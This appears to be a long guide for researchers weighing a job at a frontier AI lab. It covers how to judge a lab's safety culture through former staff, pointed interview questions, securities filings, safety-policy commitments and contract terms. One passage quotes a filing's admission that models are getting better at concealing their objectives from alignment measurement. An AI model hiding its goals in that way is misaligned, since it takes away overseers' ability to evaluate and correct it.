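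For instance, insiders might give their lab 5 out of 10 for its part in the race and 5 for how managers treat objections, while a newspaper reader might give it 3 and 7. The reader is wrong about both subjects, but the reader's average is also 5, so comparing averages would show no skew in the record. A voter might care mostly about the race, but a safety researcher with a job offer has at least as much reason to care about how managers treat objections.

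The record may not look like this. Leike and Turner made specific complaints, and others may stay quiet about daily practice because it is mostly fine. Coxon's favourable remark about Anthropic is a small piece of evidence for that.

A confidential survey could settle much of this by asking a random sample of current and former staff about each subject separately and comparing their answers with guesses made beforehand by regular readers of AI news. Staff will be more favourable than readers expect on every subject if the press is simply too harsh, and less favourable on every subject if the record is simply too kind. If dramatic criticism becomes public but routine criticism doesn't, staff will be more favourable than readers expect about their leaders' motives and less favourable about matters like code review, computing power for safety teams and what happens to people who object.

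The sample of former employees has to include people who left without saying anything. If most of them had complaints like Leike's, then the famous leavers' concerns were common. If they mostly left for better pay or a shorter commute, the famous leavers were unusual, and readers have been giving them too much weight.

Surveys only collect opinions, so some claims need checking against records. An evaluator inside a lab could randomly sample 200 recent pieces of AI-written code and count how many a person had properly read before the lab began using them. The evaluator could also count how many written safety objections changed a decision and how many got no answer. The code count might show that Coxon's remark about unchecked code was exaggerated, or that it was understated.

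## How a candidate can get accurate information before joining

A job candidate has less access than an embedded evaluator, who might sample a lab's code or count the objections it left unanswered. But between getting an offer and signing it, she is someone the lab wants to hire, and former employees who would never talk to a reporter may give her half an hour on the phone. She should use that time to look for evidence that would be different if the lab's culture were poor.

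### Which sources deserve the most weight

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the lab's safety culture is good divided by its probability if the culture is poor. An observation with a ratio of 1 doesn't help a candidate distinguish the two, however impressive it sounds. Nobody has measured these ratios for AI labs, so the figures below are guesses that illustrate the method, and a candidate can replace them with her own.

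| What the candidate finds | Chance if culture is good | Chance if culture is poor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the former staff she picked say in private that they would join again | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Two people separately describe the same launch that safety staff delayed | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| The lab kept a costly promise that outsiders can check | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| The lab writes a safety exception into her contract | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |
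| An outside evaluator that the lab chose accepts its conclusions | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Employees whom the lab introduced to her praise it | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |
| The careers page says that safety comes first | 99% | 98% | 1.0 |

If a candidate starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the lab's safety culture is good, the private talks would raise her estimate to 80%, while praise from employees the lab chose would raise it to only 53%.

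Praise from references the lab provides is weak evidence because almost any lab can find people to give it. In the earlier example of a lab where 400 of 1,000 staff were critical, the recruiter could still choose from 600 contented people and didn't need to coach any of them. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that most staff will be honest but are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". Criticism from these references is stronger evidence. In the table, it is three times as likely at a poor lab (15% against 5%), so one worried remark from a friendly reference outweighs several compliments.

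Former staff are more useful if the candidate chooses them by a rule set in advance. She could list everyone named on the team's papers from two years ago, cross out those who still work there, and contact the rest in random order. This brings in people who left quietly, whom reporters rarely interview. She could ask whether they would join again, what they tell friends who get an offer, and who would disagree with them.

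Talking privately with a candidate avoids some of the risks of speaking publicly, since the company has no post to rebut and former colleagues don't see what was said. An NDA still applies to private conversations, so the candidate should say at the start that she doesn't want confidential information. She also shouldn't mention her sources to the recruiter, because someone with unsold shares in a private lab is taking a risk to help a stranger.

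Former employees are likely to be negative about their old employer. A candidate can partly correct for this by asking people who left two different labs the same questions and comparing their answers.

### Referrals and realistic job previews

A friend at the lab may tell a candidate what contracts keep out of the public record. Sockin and colleagues raised the possibility, in a footnote to the 2022 draft of their study of NDAs and employer reviews, that people hired through referral networks may largely escape the harm if those networks pass on what NDAs conceal. Their data could not test this conjecture. If it's right, the skew does the most damage to candidates without connections, such as researchers from another country or field. A friend who still works at the lab may want the candidate as a colleague, so a friend who has left is a better source.

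There is much more evidence on realistic job previews, in which an employer deliberately tells candidates both the good and the bad about a job. Researchers have run many field experiments that randomly gave some people a preview and others none. Earnest, Allen and Landis pooled the results in 2011, and QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a 2020 summary for child welfare agencies, describes what they and three earlier reviews found:

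- The effect on how long people stayed was "very modest", and appeared only under certain conditions, such as when the tasks were complex.
- People understood their role somewhat better and began with lower expectations.
- They found the organisation less attractive but more honest.
- Previews in face-to-face meetings reduced overall turnover more than written or video ones, and those longer than an hour worked slightly better than shorter ones.
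- Previews shortly after hiring reduced turnover slightly more than previews before it.

The last result means that previews can't work only by helping unsuitable candidates say no, because people who have already started can't turn the job down. Earnest and colleagues thought that a preview makes the employer seem honest, which new staff take as a sign that it cares about them. An earlier review of 40 studies, *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998), even found that candidates who got a preview were less likely to drop out of the hiring process.

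An employer's frankness may therefore win a candidate's trust without changing her decision much. A manager who admits that the hours are long and the office is chaotic will seem candid, and she may then believe what he says about safety too, even though she can't check it. These experiments mostly tested what employers care about, such as turnover and performance, and none took place at an AI lab. A preview is still worth requesting, preferably as a long conversation with the people she would work with, but she should choose the topics.

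### Questions that are hard to answer well without a record

Interviewers at every lab will say yes if a candidate asks, "Do you take safety seriously?" A question about a particular event is harder to answer, because an interviewer who has no such event to describe must either admit it or invent one that a colleague may contradict.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer | Uninformative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
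| Which launch did the lab last delay for safety, and who decided? | A particular launch, the length of the delay, who decided and who argued against it | Nobody can think of one, although the lab has released many frontier models | "We would always delay if we had to" |
| Which safety objection lost, and what happened next? | A real disagreement, the reason it lost, and an objector who still has influence | "We always end up agreeing", or contempt for the objector | "People here push back all the time" |
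| What computing power and staff did managers promise the team last year, and what arrived? | Both figures, even as rough shares, and a reason for any gap | A researcher's figure far below the manager's | "We have plenty" |
| Why did the last three people leave the team? | Specific reasons that the leavers confirm | Reasons that the leavers contradict | "Personal reasons" |

A lab can delay a launch for reasons besides safety. In his reply to Nathan Calvin's complaints, Dario Amodei listed the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model among the company's costly actions for safety. Mowshowitz accepts that the actions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, not all of them public, forced Anthropic to act as it did. So a candidate should also ask what else was delaying the launch. The best answer would be that the model was ready to sell, customers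 were waiting, and the safety team's evidence was uncertain.

The question about an overruled objection may be the most revealing of the four. Safety staff at a good lab will sometimes be wrong, or right about a risk too small to justify a delay, so managers will sometimes have to overrule them. An interviewer who can't recall a case either doesn't know how the lab makes decisions or doesn't want to say. What happened to the person who objected matters more than who was right. If she now runs a larger team, her colleagues will have seen that it was safe to object.

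Promises about resources are the easiest to check, because the answer is a number. Reports about OpenAI's superalignment team suggest how wide the gap between promised and actual resources can be. A candidate should ask the manager and a junior researcher separately what the team actually gets, since the junior researcher knows how long experiments wait in the queue. She should also ask whether the job is still the one she applied for, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting, partway through hiring, that people who applied for work on catastrophic risks try out for other roles.

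For privacy reasons, a manager may be unable to discuss why someone left, so a refusal to answer means little. The candidate can find people who left and ask them directly.

Interviewers will sometimes say that an answer is confidential, which is often true. The candidate doesn't need to share the answer with anyone, so she can offer to sign an NDA that covers only that conversation, as long as it doesn't stop her from criticizing the lab. If the lab still refuses, it is less likely that it is only trying to keep secrets from competitors. She can also ask what happened without the technical details. An interviewer could say "A test result worried two people, the head of research postponed the launch by three weeks, and sales complained" and reveal almost nothing about the model.

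Anthropic's safety policy lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company has promised its board quarterly updates on those reports. A candidate could ask how many reports there were last year and how many the company substantiated. Zero reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. A few reports, with an example of a change they led to, would be more reassuring.

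### When former staff decline to talk

Suppose a candidate thinks a lab's culture is equally likely to be good or poor. She writes to eight former employees, and five decline to talk. She guesses that a former employee declines with probability 0.6 if the culture is poor and 0.4 if it is good, perhaps because people who had bad experiences fear getting into trouble for talking.

1. Each refusal multiplies the odds of a poor culture by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Five refusals multiply them by about 7.6.
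2. Each agreement to talk multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Three agreements multiply them by about 0.30.
3. Together these give 7.6 × 0.30, or 2.25. The odds of a poor culture are now 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%.

The three agreements cancel three of the refusals, so she has learned only as much as if she had asked two people and both had declined. The result also depends on her guesses, and the probability is 60% if she uses 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.6 and 0.4.

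The three people's answers should count for more. If all three say they would join again, and each such answer is twice as likely under a good culture, the odds of a poor culture fall to 2.25 / 8, or a probability of about 22%.

All of this assumes that the eight people decided separately. If they all signed the same exit contract barring them from discussing the lab, they may decline to talk regardless of what they think of its culture. If people who signed decline with probability 0.6 at good and poor labs alike, each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the candidate is back at 50%.

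The only evidence left is the contract. If 60% of labs with poor cultures use such a contract and 40% of those with good ones do, the contract raises the probability of a poor culture to 60%. More refusals can't raise it further. If all eight had declined, the original calculation would have given 96%, but with a shared contract the probability would still be 60%.

A contract that forbids only criticism also skews what a candidate hears in conversation. If three people agree to talk, they may be the ones with nothing bad to say, so their praise is weaker evidence than it seems.

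A candidate can sometimes find out whether a contract is the reason people won't talk to her. She can ask each of them, although someone under a concealment clause may be unable to answer, and a canary settles the question only for the person who posts it. She can look for people who left under different terms, for example before and after OpenAI dropped its standard non-disparagement clause in May 2024. Or she can ask the lab to confirm in writing that former members of the team may speak to her about how it handles safety. If it agrees, later refusals mean more because the contract no longer explains them. If it won't, that choice is the lab's own and is probably more informative than the five refusals were.

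### Documents with legal force

Investors can sue over a false statement in a securities filing, while one on a careers page rarely has consequences. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its Form S-1, the document American companies must submit before first selling shares to the public. Lawyers check such a document closely, but regulators don't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents.

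The threat of lawsuits also makes such filings long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. A candidate can skip most sentences built on "could" and look for statements about the present. One such statement, quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), is that Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. That supports half of what Jacob Coxon said about AI-written code at the labs. It doesn't show whether staff check the code carefully, so the candidate could ask about that in an interview.

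Nolan also quotes an admission that Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. Someone about to join an alignment team would be working on this problem.

Comparing versions of a filing is often more informative than reading one version. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amendment of 2 November, a week after the first filing, added that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The new wording is closer to what METR had read in Anthropic's private August report than to the public version. Lawyers' caution, new data or METR's forthcoming assessment could explain the change, but a candidate who had compared the versions would have known to ask about it.

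A filing also shows who would win a serious disagreement. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. So a candidate's opinion of the seven founders matters more than the design of the trust.

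Even a legally careful document is written for a particular audience. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the same month, Amodei told Calvin how much the company had sacrificed for safety. Both accounts may be accurate, but investors like to hear that safety requires little sacrifice, while safety researchers like to hear that the company is giving up a lot for it. A candidate should therefore give extra weight to the sacrifices for safety that a company describes to investors, since it has little reason to exaggerate them to that audience.

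Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't show how managers treat objections, because securities law focuses on what might cost shareholders money. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else.

Candidates should also check which of a lab's safety commitments are legally binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53. Calvin complained that the company's compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended having two documents as necessary for flexibility. A candidate who cares about a particular promise should find out which document contains it, because a regulator can act only on the compliance framework.

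### Checking promises against later conduct

The simplest method is for the candidate to list the lab's promises and record, for each one, the date, the exact words, what would count as keeping it, and what happened. She should choose the promises before looking up the outcomes, or she will tend to remember the ones that fit her opinion.

Some promises are more binding than others. GovAI, a research institute in Oxford, points out that Anthropic's new safety roadmap contains public goals and "no hard commitments", although the company says it will report on its progress and that failure would "reflect poorly" on it (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Missing such a goal would be disappointing, but it wouldn't break a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the February 2026 rewrite, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company could always have revised the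 policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression that it was giving up that freedom. Anyone who joined because of that impression had misjudged how binding the policy was.

These are some of the commitments in the July 2026 version of the policy, with ways to check them:

| Commitment | How a candidate can check it |
|---|---|
| Share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees | Ask whether her role would be one of them |
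| Commission an outside review of compliance with the policy's procedures about once a year | Ask when the last one finished and what it found |
| Delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Almost impossible, since the company itself judges whether it has a clear lead |
| Allow staff, former staff and candidates to raise safety concerns publicly | Read the contract |

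The policy's changelog shows which commitments have been weakened and which strengthened, and a fair list has to include both. Until July, Anthropic had promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now shows most of them a version with minimal redactions, on the grounds that the company is growing and some information is very sensitive. That reason is plausible, but the change is still a loss, because employees who see the full report are the people best placed to object if the public version misleads. In April, a change in the other direction gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

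80,000 Hours recommends looking for expensive signs of a company's intentions, such as large investments and corporate deals, and relying less on statements. Amodei's list includes several, among them Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China and its clash with the Pentagon, and Calvin's includes $500 billion of deals for computing power. A candidate can ask whether a company that cared only about money and its public image would have done the same. Such a company would also build more data centres. It would have less reason to turn away paying customers, though doing so may also please politicians.

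Most of these signs concern policy and strategy. A lab could turn down a lot of money on principle while its managers ignore a worried engineer, so the list can't replace the conversations.

### What to ask for in the contract

A candidate has the most bargaining power after the lab has made an offer and before she accepts. OpenAI's former staff had much less by the time they saw their exit papers. A candidate can reasonably request:

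- every document she would have to sign on leaving, together with the equity plan and any company agreement that governs her shares
- written confirmation that the lab can't cancel vested equity, or shut her out of share sales, because she refuses to sign something or criticises the company
- an exception for safety concerns that covers confidentiality as well as disparagement
- permission to disclose that any such agreement exists
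- a sentence stating that no later agreement overrides these terms unless it names them.

The third item needs careful wording. A candidate can ask Anthropic to copy its published promise on non-disparagement into her contract, so that the company can't change it without her agreement, but she would still need protection from the NDA. A broader exception might let her give her honest opinion of how the company handles safety and describe in general terms how it made a decision, as long as she doesn't reveal model designs, security details or dangerous test results. It should depend on what she reasonably believes, so that she doesn't have to prove a danger before mentioning it.

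Before she resigns from her current job, the candidate should consult a lawyer who represents employees in the state or country where she would work. Rules on these clauses vary, and whistleblower laws may protect her less than she assumes. A few hours of advice costs very little compared with the equity. Anthropic paid for Neel Nanda's lawyer, so asking a lab to cover the bill isn't unreasonable.

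The lab's response is also evidence, though sometimes weak. A large company may refuse to change its standard contract for a junior researcher simply because it never does, and a recruiter may be puzzled by the question only because few candidates ask it. Refusing to show the exit terms at all is a worse sign, since showing a document is easy.

### The published advice on joining

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at AI labs as "it's complicated". Its guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, draws on three surveys of people it considers experts. It favours roles aimed directly at catastrophic risks, such as safety research, security and work on release policies, because labs have the strongest models, the most computing power and the people who know those models best. It advises against most other jobs, including research to make models more capable, unless the candidate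 has great confidence in the company's leaders.

Its main argument against joining is that almost any work that helps a lab succeed also speeds up AI, which leaves less time to make it safe. One reply is that safety work may reduce risk by more than the speedup adds. Another is that a slower start could lead to a more abrupt jump later, once more computing power is available. But 80,000 Hours rejects the common excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. The lab presumably made the offer because it expected this candidate to do the work better than the next one, so if the work is harmful, hiring this candidate would make the harm worse.

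80,000 Hours' 2026 page for people who already work at labs, *What should you do next?*, makes a stronger case for being inside. It says employees have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and that OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. That shows employees can change some things, but it is weaker evidence that they can influence launches, where the company has more to lose by giving way. The older guide warns that wanting to influence a lab's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

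Critics think this advice is too generous to the labs. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that 80,000 Hours kept recommending Anthropic to engineers after the company had moved from cautious research towards selling models to Amazon and the military. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that it has a tie to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The guide does list drawbacks, such as stress, pressure to conform and pay so high that people stay too long, but a candidate should know about the connection.

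How much effort a candidate should spend investigating a company's culture depends on the job. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however responsible the company is, while communications work for an irresponsible company clearly isn't. A researcher whose results matter only if managers act on them depends on the culture much more than a security engineer does. If she can't find out enough about it, she could work at a government institute, a university or a non-profit such as METR or Redwood Research instead. She would give up access to the strongest models, and would still have to ask about her new employer's culture.

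### Planning for being wrong

A candidate can't find out in advance how a lab will behave under pressure it hasn't yet faced, for instance when a model worth billions of dollars gets an ambiguous test result a week before a rival's launch. The lab's managers may not know either. She also can't learn about events that everyone present must keep secret, and a culture that was good when she asked may get worse if the staff doubles or a new head of research takes over. Nor can she be sure of her own future judgment. 80,000 Hours spoke to people who warned that colleagues can gradually change a newcomer's mind through social influence instead of good arguments.

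A candidate can't eliminate the chance of a mistake, so she should make it easy to leave if she has made one. Suppose she still believes after her research that there is a 30% chance the culture is poor. If a visa, unvested shares and a lack of savings would keep her there for four years, her expected loss is 30% of 48 months, or about 14 months. More interviews might cut the chance to 20%, which would save about 5 months, while arranging her life so that she could leave after one year would save about 11 months.

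A candidate can keep enough savings to live on for a year and avoid a mortgage that only a lab's salary could pay. She can stay in touch with the employer she turned down, and with friends whose incomes don't depend on the lab. If she needs a visa, she can ask an immigration lawyer, before she starts the job, which other employers could sponsor her and how quickly.

Before her first day, she should also write down what would make her leave, specifically enough that she couldn't easily explain it away. For example, she might decide to leave if her team has received less than half of its promised computing power by June, if a colleague loses influence after objecting to a launch, or if managers move her to product work. She could give a copy to a friend outside the company and agree to go through it together after six months, when she will know the answers to most of the questions she asked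 in her interviews.
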